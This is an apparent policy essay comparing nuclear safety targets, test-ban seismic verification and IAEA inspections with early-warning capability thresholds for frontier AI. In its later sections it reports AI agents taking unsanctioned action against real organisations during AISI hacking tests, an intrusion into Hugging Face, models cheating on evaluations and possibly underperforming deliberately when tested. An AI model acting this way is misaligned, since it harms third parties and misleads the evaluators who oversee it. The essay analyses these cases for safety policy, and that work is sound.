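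Critics objected to the study's comparisons, incomplete data, flawed calculations and limited peer review, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review committee under the physicist Harold Lewis, which praised the method but found that the study team had greatly understated its uncertainty. The NRC partly rejected the study in January 1979. The study's defenders thought this too harsh. The *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on work by the electricity industry's research institute, argued that the study's figures could be too optimistic by a factor of four at most and were more likely too pessimistic.

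About ten weeks after the NRC's decision, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve had stuck open, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers when regulators worried mostly about a large pipe rupturing. The accident restored the study's reputation, but it did not confirm the estimate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The United States has had one such accident at a commercial plant of this type in roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one by now would be about 22% if Rasmussen's figure were exactly right.

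Later assessments also produced totals that are hard to trust. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group critical of the industry, compared two plants in Tennessee with the same design and owner. Analysts first calculated that Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely to have an accident as Sequoyah, then revised this to twice as likely. Such a large revision suggests that the result depended heavily on the analysts' assumptions. An event tree can show engineers which pump to improve even when the total is off by a factor of ten, but a regulator who compares the total with a limit needs a more accurate figure.

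### From a tolerated risk to a target

In 1986 the NRC set two objectives for how much risk it would tolerate from a nuclear plant. For an average person living near a plant, the chance of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the chance of a prompt death from all other accidents. If about 5 people in 10,000 die in accidents each year, a reactor may add a yearly risk of one in two million. The chance of a fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the chance from all other causes. If about 2 people in 1,000 die of cancer each year, the plant may add a yearly risk of one in 500,000.

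These limits depend on a judgement about how much risk is tolerable, on which people disagreed. Many industry commenters wanted 1%, which would have permitted ten times the risk. The NRC published a provisional version in 1983 and evaluated it before adopting the final text. The final goals were a policy statement and not a regulation, but they influenced which safety improvements the NRC required.

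To compare a plant with these goals, analysts would have to estimate how radioactive material would spread, who would breathe it in and how many people would leave in time. Regulators therefore often use a simpler measure, the frequency of core damage, which is easier to assess than deaths and must usually come before them. Capability thresholds for AI are similar in both respects.

In 1988, an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear body, recommended a common target for severe core damage of less than about once in 10,000 reactor-years at existing plants and once in 100,000 at future plants. The group kept the target in the revised edition of the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants*. Most national regulators have adopted the target as a minimum, according to *Whither Safety* (2009).

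Their agreement on one rough number did not produce common rules. The OECD-NEA (2011), the nuclear agency of the OECD countries, found that all regulators have safety goals but express them in many different ways. The differences are hard to resolve because regulators derived their goals from different principles and assumptions. They remain after decades of operating reactors, even though the basic designs are public and everyone understands core damage in much the same way.

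### The target and the accident record

Five large power reactors have suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. The world's reactors have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, so about one reactor has been damaged per 4,000 reactor-years. That is two and a half times the rate in the IAEA group's target, though the comparison depends on how one counts.

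| Method of counting | Number | Reactor-years | Observed rate | Chance of at least this many if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reactors, all years | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 5% |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 | 32% |
| Damaged reactors since the 1988 target | 3 | 15,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 19% |
| Accidents since the 1988 target | 1 | 15,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 78% |

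The chances in the last column assume that events are independent, so they are unreliable in the rows that count each Fukushima reactor separately. A single tsunami melted three cores there by flooding the site's emergency generators and electrical equipment, as in the flood example. The count also leaves out older and smaller reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966.

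The accident record is therefore consistent with the industry having met the target since adopting it, or having missed it by a factor of two, and is too short to prove either. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, regulators would need about 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which would take the world's roughly 440 reactors almost 70 years. The target for future plants would take ten times as long to check. So regulators have to judge plants mainly by calculation and inspection, even though reactors are among the most closely studied machines in the world.

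### Scales and notifications come after the accident

The Soviet government did not announce the Chernobyl accident until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout, two days after the explosion. In September 1986, five months after the accident, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to inform the IAEA and any countries that may be affected when a radioactive release could harm people in another country.

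The International Nuclear Event Scale followed in 1990. It has seven levels, each about ten times as severe as the one below. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Three Mile Island rates 5, while Chernobyl and Fukushima rate 7. The scale helps officials explain an event to the public in terms that people in other countries will recognise.

The convention's duty to notify begins once something has gone wrong, so neighbours may have time to shelter, but nobody has time to prevent the accident. The word "early" in its name can therefore mislead people looking for a model for AI. The event scale rates accidents that have already begun, so it is not a warning threshold either. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima at 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the tsunami, as they learned how much radioactive material had escaped.

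Reports of minor events can reveal a danger if somebody studies them. In December 1999 a storm flooded parts of the Blayais plant near Bordeaux and disabled some of its safety equipment. The event was rated only 2 because it released nothing and the reactors stayed cool, but it showed that one flood could defeat several protections at once, more than 11 years before Fukushima. An AI incident scale would have the same limitation. It could rate the attack on Hugging Face by the damage it did, but its rating of a minor incident might greatly understate the danger the incident revealed.

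### Geneva, 1958

Nuclear tests were much easier for experts to measure. By the late 1950s, fallout had created pressure for a test ban, and governments wanted to know whether they could catch a country that cheated. Tests in the air or the sea were relatively easy to detect. The only evidence of a deep underground test that would reach other countries was *seismic waves*, vibrations that travel through the Earth and closely resemble those of an earthquake.

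President Eisenhower called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to a political agreement. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev at first objected that a test ban was a political matter that scientists could not settle, but then agreed to the talks. Experts from eight countries, four on each side of the Cold War, met in Geneva in July and August 1958. They had records of just one contained underground explosion, the American Rainier test of 1957. Its yield was 1.7 kilotons, equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT.

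The experts planned to tell explosions from earthquakes by the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station, whereas in an earthquake it first moves down at some of them. The method needs many stations, and more of them if the network must identify smaller explosions. Richards and Zavales (1996) recount in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events of one kiloton or more would take about 650. The British suggested 160 to 170 land posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events at 5 kilotons.

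The conference recommended a system based on the British plan, so the 5-kiloton limit was a compromise between cost, intrusion and sensitivity, not a level below which tests were harmless. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes the experts' estimate that each year the system would be unable to tell 20 to 100 earthquakes on land from 5-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, but the delegations did not agree on who could order an inspection.

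The agreement lasted only a few months. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, the Hardtack II series. The following January, the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the network's limit would be nearer 20 kilotons than 5. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, the physicist James Fisk, who had led the American experts in Geneva, considered the new data much more reliable than Rainier's. Soviet officials refused for months to look at the new data.

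### When experts split along national lines

In late 1959 the two governments sent their scientists back to Geneva to examine the data together. They argued over almost everything, as Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, shows from the transcripts. Each side proposed a formula to connect an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, with its seismic magnitude *M*:

- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
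- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The American and Soviet formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons but differ for small explosions, which were the ones in dispute. A one-kiloton test has a magnitude of 3.65 by the American formula and 4.2 by the Soviet one. Small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, so the Americans expected 25,000 earthquakes a year above the magnitude of a one-kiloton test, while the Soviets expected only 3,000.

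The difference came partly from the choice of data. Soviet seismologists left out stations about 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres from the explosions, where a layer in the Earth weakens the waves. The weakening is real, but leaving out these stations also raised the average magnitude and made tests seem easier to detect. The Americans kept all the stations and accused the Soviets of distorting the numbers. The head of the Soviet delegation complained that the talks were "boiling down to horse-trading".

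The experts also disagreed about how well a country could cheat by hiding a test. American physicists had calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. An American panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. The Soviet scientists at first refused to discuss the idea, then attacked the theory, and eventually accepted it in principle but doubted that anyone could do it in practice. Later American experience supported their doubts. The United States planned a cavity for a test of only 100 tons at a cost of $3.2 million, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting to build the cavity.

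The scientists split entirely by nationality. In the American delegation, Hans Bethe wanted a test ban and Albert Latter opposed one, but both defended the cavity theory. Barth found no evidence that the Soviet scientists were insincere. There was so little data that sincere experts could choose defensible assumptions that suited their governments.

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. Governments carried out more than 1,500 underground tests over the next three decades, which gave the experts the data they had lacked. The American seismologist Carl Romney had told Congress in 1959 that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number had turned out to be roughly zero.

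The main reason was a better method, which compares waves along the Earth's surface with waves through its interior. When an earthquake and an explosion send equally strong waves through the interior, the earthquake's surface waves are on average more than six times as large. Seismologists discovered this too late for the negotiations. The 1958 plan relied instead on first movements, which proved very unreliable because background noise often hides them. The threshold that experts negotiated in 1958 therefore depended on a poor method, although the network they planned was better than they realized.

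### The dispute over 150 kilotons

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. Ringdal (1987), a Norwegian seismologist, noted that this reduced the size of tests but not their number. The limit also required each side to measure the other's explosions from thousands of kilometres away, and an error in converting seismic magnitude to yield could look like a treaty violation.

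Richards and Zavales give the formulas that seismologists later established for the two countries' main test sites:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

Differences in the rock around the explosion and along the waves' path make a Soviet test look larger than an American test of the same yield. By the second formula, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and wrongly conclude that the Soviets had tested at three times the treaty limit.

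American analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the official correction was too small. More recordings from distant stations could not settle the argument, because everyone already had the magnitudes and disagreed about how to convert them into yields. The two governments needed explosions at the Soviet site whose yields both sides accepted.

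In a joint experiment in 1988, American and Soviet scientists each took equipment to the other country's test site, measured an explosion from close by, and compared the result with seismic readings. The two governments agreed on detailed verification rules in 1990, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force that December, 16 years after they had signed it. Seismic readings had provided estimates of an explosion's size from the beginning, but the treaty's limit could be verified reliably only after the two countries had calibrated those estimates together.

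### Twenty years of joint trials

Seismologists from many countries had by then worked together for more than a decade. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history of the Group of Scientific Experts by an Italian member, says two Swedish researchers left a 1973 meeting convinced that occasional conferences would achieve nothing. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and the UN-linked disarmament conference in Geneva established it in July 1976. The Group's task was to design an international monitoring system, including stations, communications and data centres, and did not include judging whether a test ban was desirable.

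The United States took part from the first session, and Soviet experts had joined by the fourth, a year later. Members began with a common format for their data. Each station would routinely report a few measurements of every signal, such as its arrival time and strength. Other countries could then request the full recording of any event that interested them. This kept the data manageable when the network still relied on telex, and meant that no country had to accept another's summary of an important event.

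The Group then tested its design on natural earthquakes, which occur every day and are not politically sensitive. It ran three global trials, each more ambitious than the last.

| Trial | What participants exchanged or built |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly basic measurements, over the communications network that weather services use |
| 1991 | Measurements and full recordings, which centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed |
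| 1995–2000 | A prototype of a single international data centre, with the participation of over 50 countries |

Governments adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and its monitoring organisation took over the prototype's software and many of its staff. The planned network includes 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. Richards and Zavales estimate that the primary stations can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America. If the Nevada formula holds for such small explosions, that corresponds to about 0.15 kilotons, compared with the 5 kilotons of 1958. The treaty has still not entered into force, because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The network operates anyway and detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

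### Why the later experts agreed

The experts of 1959 already had a physical signal that no government could withhold, because an explosion shakes the ground in other countries. They still could not agree, because the signal was open to interpretation and nearly all the useful data came from one side's tests. The Group's members, by contrast, shared data from their own stations and processed the same earthquakes. When two centres located an earthquake in different places, they had a common problem to solve, and neither government had a stake in the answer.

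Better relations between the superpowers might explain the agreement just as well, but they are probably not the whole explanation, because the Group held its first global trial in 1984, when relations were very poor. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) concludes that scientists can prepare the technical basis for a treaty even when governments have not committed themselves to negotiations. Joint trials gave the diplomats a tested system to adopt but could not make them want a ban, and the treaty came only after the Cold War.

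AI meets some of the conditions that helped the seismologists.

| Condition | Nuclear tests | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that owners cannot withhold | Seismic waves cross borders | Lacking: large data centres are visible, but not what their models can do |
| Shared data | Every participant contributed recordings | Partly met: anyone can test open-weight models, but developers control access to closed ones |
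| Joint trials by rivals | Three global trials and the experiment of 1988 | Mostly lacking: several national institutes tested models together in 2024 and 2025, but without China |
| A stable object | The physics of explosions does not change | Lacking: new models appear every few months |
| Concealment is difficult | Hiding a sizeable test requires a huge cavity | Lacking: a model may lower its own scores at almost no cost |

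AI is even further from meeting the conditions for a reactor-style safety goal. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails because thousands of similar pumps have run for decades. Nobody has comparable figures for how often an AI agent escapes its restrictions, and figures for one model may not apply to the next. Shared causes of failure would also be a severe problem, because all copies of a model have the same flaws. A situation that defeats the safeguards on one copy may defeat them on all the others, much as one tsunami disabled three reactors.

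### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea a month later. The proposal is hard to assess because the agency has several jobs. It promotes peaceful nuclear technology, writes safety standards, receives accident notifications and checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. A separate organisation runs the network that detects nuclear tests.

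Most supporters probably have nuclear inspections in mind, which work because inspectors can count something. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and its inspectors aim to discover within about a month if that amount of separated plutonium goes missing. This measurable threshold gives some warning before anyone has built a weapon.

AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material is the specialised chips that developers use to train frontier models. Few companies make them, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Inspectors could count chips and perhaps verify how long a training run lasted. But training compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and controlling the chips would not give anyone control of the finished model. An inventory check can reveal that plutonium has been stolen, but not that a model has been copied, because the original stays in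 place.

The inspections also depend on a political bargain that would suit AI badly. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspection of their nuclear material and receive access to peaceful technology in return. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, let inspectors into only the sites they choose. An AI agency on the same terms would have little access to those two countries, where nearly all frontier developers work. Countries that accept full inspection can still hide weapons work. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly checking its declared sites.

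The IAEA's other jobs would be easier to copy. An AI body could receive reports of serious incidents without knowing how to measure dangerous capabilities, although it would depend on developers to recognise and report them. It could also publish safety standards, as the IAEA does for reactors, mostly as recommendations that national regulators apply. But the IAEA's standards are based on thousands of reactor-years of experience, and an AI body would have very little experience to use when writing its first ones.

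An AI counterpart to the Group of Scientific Experts would suit the current science better. American, Chinese and other testers could start with open-weight models. The teams would run the same tests, exchange full records and investigate any differences in their results. To check whether the tests work, they could include models that one team had secretly trained to hide an ability, just as seismologists needed explosions of known yield to check their methods. The UN's AI panel does not do this, because its task is to assess existing research.

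Such a group would face difficulties that the seismologists did not. VERTIC warns that the model is harder to apply even to nuclear disarmament, where inspectors must deal with many kinds of material, equipment and facilities, some of them secret. AI testing is similarly broad. Scientists could share earthquake recordings freely, whereas a detailed test of whether a model can help make a pathogen might itself help an attacker. It would be safer to begin with cyber tests on simulated networks. The group would also have to work much faster than the seismologists, who took eight years to hold their first global trial.

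## Whether a threshold can give warning in time

An international group of AI testers would be useful only if somebody could act on its results before a model reached a red line. Whether that is possible depends on how fast models improve and how long people need to respond.

A working early warning has four parts. The *signal* is a change that comes before the harm, and the *detection method* is how people notice it. The *lead time* is the time between noticing the signal and the harm. The *agreed response* is what particular people have committed to do in that time. A town on a river can use high water upstream as its signal and a gauge to detect it. If the water takes ten hours to arrive and evacuation takes six, the warning works as long as somebody reads the gauge at least every four hours and knows who orders the evacuation.

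For a frontier model, the signal would be a rise in an ability that normally comes before the forbidden one, and testers would detect it with a dangerous-capability evaluation. Someone must also decide beforehand how strong the evidence has to be.

### When weak evidence is enough

Meteorologists use the *cost-loss rule* for such decisions. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid, and *p* the probability that the harm will otherwise occur. Acting always costs *C*, and doing nothing loses *pL* on average, so acting is cheaper on average when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If gritting a town's roads costs £20,000 and prevents £200,000 of damage on an icy night, the town should grit whenever the chance of ice exceeds 10%.

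For a catastrophe, the rule justifies action at much lower probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that delaying a model costs $2 billion and would prevent a possible disaster costing $2 trillion. The delay is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster exceeds 0.1%. A government that ordered 100 such delays, each at a 1% chance, would expect 99 of them to be unnecessary. All 100 would cost $200 billion but avoid an expected loss of $2 trillion.

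Even a poor test can supply enough evidence to justify delaying a model. Suppose delay is justified when a model has at least a 0.1% chance of causing the disaster. If one new model in 2,000 would cause it, the chance for any given model is 0.05%, too low to justify delaying them all. Now suppose a test flags 80% of the dangerous models but also 10% of the safe ones. A flagged model has about a 0.4% chance of being dangerous, four times the level that justifies delay, even though about 249 of every 250 flags are false alarms.

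The rule can also lead experts who disagree about the danger to support the same measure. If one puts the chance of disaster at 0.5% and another at 20%, both estimates exceed 0.1%, so both experts should favour the delay. They would disagree only about measures expensive enough to have a threshold between their estimates.

The rule is easy to abuse, because anyone who assumes a large enough loss can justify almost any action. But *L* includes only the loss that the action would avoid. A two-month delay avoids nothing if the developer then releases the model unchanged. *C* also has to include the harm that a delay does, for example to defenders who needed the model to stop an attack.

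Repeated false alarms also lead people to stop responding to warnings. This is especially serious when developers compete. If nine developers obey a warning and a tenth releases a dangerous model, the nine lose time and the disaster still happens. Officials can protect their credibility by publishing probabilities, since a warning of a 1% chance isn't proven wrong when nothing happens. Catastrophes are too rare to show whether those probabilities were accurate, so officials would have to check an easier prediction, such as whether the flagged models turned out to have the ability they were flagged for.

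### How far below the red line?

Suppose testers examine models every three months, the response takes six months, and the tests understate a model's ability by a factor of 1.5. In the worst case, the ability passes the warning line the day after a test. Testers notice almost three months later, and the response is complete six months after that, so the ability has been growing for nine months. If it doubles every *D* months, it has multiplied by 2^(9/*D*). The true ability was also 1.5 times the measured one from the start. The warning line must therefore lie below the red line by a factor of

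2^(9/*D*) × 1.5.

This margin is a factor of about 7 if the ability doubles every four months and about 3.7 if it doubles every seven months. For example, if the red line were the ability to complete an attack that would take a human expert 160 hours, the warning line would be at about 22 hours in the faster case and 44 hours in the slower one.

If officials underestimate how fast an ability is growing, they can lose most of their warning time. Suppose they plan for it to double every seven months, but it actually doubles every four. The growth they expected over nine months then takes only about five. If testers need the full three months to notice, about two months remain for a response that takes six.

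### How fast abilities are growing

METR's main measure of growth is the *50% time horizon*, the human working time of tasks at which a model should succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR usually pays skilled people to attempt each task, runs the model on it six times, and fits a curve relating the model's success to the human time. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

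The UK's AISI uses a similar method for hacking tasks, but requires 80% reliability and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads or writes). The table gives the doubling times from METR (2026) and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and the margin each would require in the example above.

| Measurement | Doubling time | Warning line must be lower by a factor of |
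|---|---|---|
| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 6.5 months | 3.9 |
| METR, software tasks since 2023 | 4.3 months | 6.4 |
| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 2.9 months | 12.8 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 3.3 |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.7 |
| METR's data since late 2024 at 80% reliability, as AISI calculates it | 4.2 months | 6.6 |

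AISI's estimate of the doubling time fell from 8 months to 4.7 within three months. Anyone who set a warning line in November 2025 would have had to lower it in February. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of faster growth. METR's figures depend on the choice of tasks as well as the period. When it revised its task collection in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In March, after publishing these figures, METR corrected an error in its measurements.

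The doubling time is nevertheless more reliable than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, argues that policymakers should watch the slope of the curve more than the current point on it. That is good advice for planning, but telling whether a model has crossed a threshold depends on knowing its current point. If horizons double every four months, an error of a factor of 2.3 in a model's horizon amounts to almost five months of progress.

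Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid growth since 2023 may have come from crossing this easy range, in which case the calculation would underestimate the lead time for longer tasks.

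Critics also doubt that test results show what AI can do at work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that real ability is much lower, and grows more slowly, than the charts suggest. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives some of the OpenAI figures. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. They improved rapidly but were still far from reliable at tasks well within the time horizons that METR reports for leading models.

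If Naam is right, thresholds based on benchmarks will give early and expensive warnings. His argument is less reassuring about cyberattacks than about research. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check whether an answer is right. Success is also easy to check in hacking, where an attacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked and can try again if it has not.

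The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but developers release models at intervals. In AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, no model succeeded before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. A test that records only success or failure can miss all the progress in between. AISI divides an earlier simulation, The Last Ones, into 32 steps and counts how many a model completes, so officials could set a warning line at a given step, such as step 20.

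### Did the thresholds of 2025 and 2026 give warning?

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent in July. Both decisions to act without proof fit the cost-loss rule, because safeguards cost a company much less than withholding a model.

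Here the thresholds did give warning, and the developers acted on it before anyone documented an attack. AISI later found that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely as those using only the internet to write a workable laboratory protocol for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. This finding supports the companies' caution, although writing a protocol is only one stage of an attack. Nobody can tell whether the safeguards prevented any attacks, and each company could protect only its own models.

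In cybersecurity the warning was shorter. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, again as a precaution, and announced on 1 September that Astra met the Critical threshold. The seven months between them would have been just long enough for the six-month response in the example. But OpenAI defines the two levels by the kind of threat a model poses, not by the time people need to prepare, so nothing guaranteed a gap that long. Outsiders had less than four weeks' notice, because OpenAI first said on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra.

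OpenAI was again the one to act, releasing Astra with safeguards against misuse within days of the announcement. The commentator Goryachev notes that the model was switched off for business customers until an administrator enabled it.

The British government's hardest cybersecurity test came too late to give warning about Astra. AISI published the results on 1 December, three months after OpenAI had declared GPT-6 Astra Critical. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months building and securing the test, Zero Energy, and that AI solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its fastest run cost about $50.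 An ability that doubles every four months grows about 2.4-fold in the five months it takes to build such a test, so testers have to design for models much better than those they know.

Defenders can still use the results as a warning about open-weight models. These models now lag by four to seven months in cyber ability, less than the six to ten months AISI measured for those released between January and September 2025. If the current lag holds, open-weight models will match GPT-6 Astra between January and April 2027. Defenders who waited for AISI's December results would have one to four months to prepare.

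Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded the same day, according to Help Net Security. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to repair software flaws within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect exposed systems that they cannot repair. A company can start making repairs that fast soon after the advice if it has prepared to do so, but replacing old systems can easily take longer than four months.

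No capability threshold gave warning of the intrusions that AI agents carried out during tests. On 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had run one hacking challenge 122 times, using several models with access to the open internet and some safety filters turned off. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

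The institute then paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes: stricter control of internet access, monitoring of tests as they run, and a review of test design. The institute resumed most of its testing around the start of October. The testers did act, but the signal they acted on was the harmful activity itself, so it gave no advance warning.

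Incidents of this kind show that a threshold for releasing a model can come too late, because the model may do harm during testing. Developers and institutes also need a threshold for starting a risky test. For instance, before connecting a model to the internet, they could require it to complete many runs on a sealed network without leaving its assigned task. A few runs would not be enough, because an agent that misbehaves in 8% of runs, roughly the rate in AISI's challenge, will show no misbehaviour in ten independent runs about 43% of the time.

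Self-improvement is the least clear case. METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and found that its models were improving almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR attributed about 80% of it to AI, with great uncertainty.

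thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra, after reading the findings, wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. If she is right, the threshold gave outsiders no advance warning. Outsiders also cannot easily check her judgement, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

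### What weakens the signal

A test is *saturated* when the best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer measure their improvement. METR warns that its measurements are unreliable above 16 hours, which is below the 22-hour warning line in the example. AISI found that without its token limit, models succeeded so often that it could not calculate a time horizon. Its collection includes only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with the limit. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

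Test estimates become imprecise even before models reach the limit of what the tests can measure. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. If horizons double every four months, that interval represents more than eight months of progress. If a warning threshold fell inside it, officials could not tell whether the model had crossed it recently, long ago or not at all. METR had doubled its number of long tasks to 31 by then, but it had timed people on only five of them.

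When a model reaches the top score on a test, harder tests can still measure progress for a while. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a benchmark called ExploitBench, so that benchmark cannot measure further improvement. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes the model's results on the security company Irregular's own set of challenges. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at three levels of difficulty and discovered new flaws in widely used software. But it left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none at the highest level, so these challenges can still show further progress.

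*Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability by giving it suitable instructions, tools and computing time. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated networks, 40 times the limit in its shorter tasks, and believes that many models would improve further with more. An attacker who uses more tokens than the testers did may therefore get more capability from a model than they measured. Results also depend on the software that supports the model. When METR ran one set of tasks with two different sets of supporting software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes with one and 164 with the other, though chance may explain some of the difference.

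Developers can also improve a model between tests without giving it a new name. AISI received a later version of Claude Mythos Preview after its first round of testing, and that version became the first model to complete both simulated networks AISI then had. A rule that required only one test per named model would have missed the improvement.

If models can recognise tests, the tests may understate their ability by more as they improve. The calculation above assumes a constant factor of 1.5. If a model deliberately underperforms enough to raise the factor to 3, officials lose one doubling, which is four of their six months when abilities double every four months. According to its *Progress Report* (2025), METR tried to rule out deliberate underperformance in GPT-5. It had an AI system review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist. METR concluded that such underperformance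 was unlikely, but this evidence depends on the reasoning being honest and on OpenAI's cooperation.

The same review caught GPT-5 cheating many times. Cheating instead inflates the score, because a model that exploits a fault in the marking seems able to do tasks it cannot do. An assessor who ignored cheating might raise a false alarm, while one who dismissed every suspicious success might miss a real ability. METR flags suspicious runs both automatically and by hand, and several people review them, which is one reason its evaluations take at least one to two weeks.

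A threshold also gives no warning about a model that nobody has tested. METR says it has to skip some releases because its capacity is limited, and its published list of recent models without a time horizon includes Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5.

### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice the *evidence dilemma*. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI stresses the danger of waiting, since it may be too late to act by the time the evidence exists. In the lead-time example, waiting for one more test improves the evidence but uses up three months. Waiting makes sense only if the next result could change the decision and would still leave time to respond.

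People who urge patience can also fairly point out that if a government had written Zero Energy into law as its early-warning threshold, the threshold would have been obsolete the first time anyone used it. Laws are slow to change, so a legislature would do better to require a margin of safety and let testers update the test.

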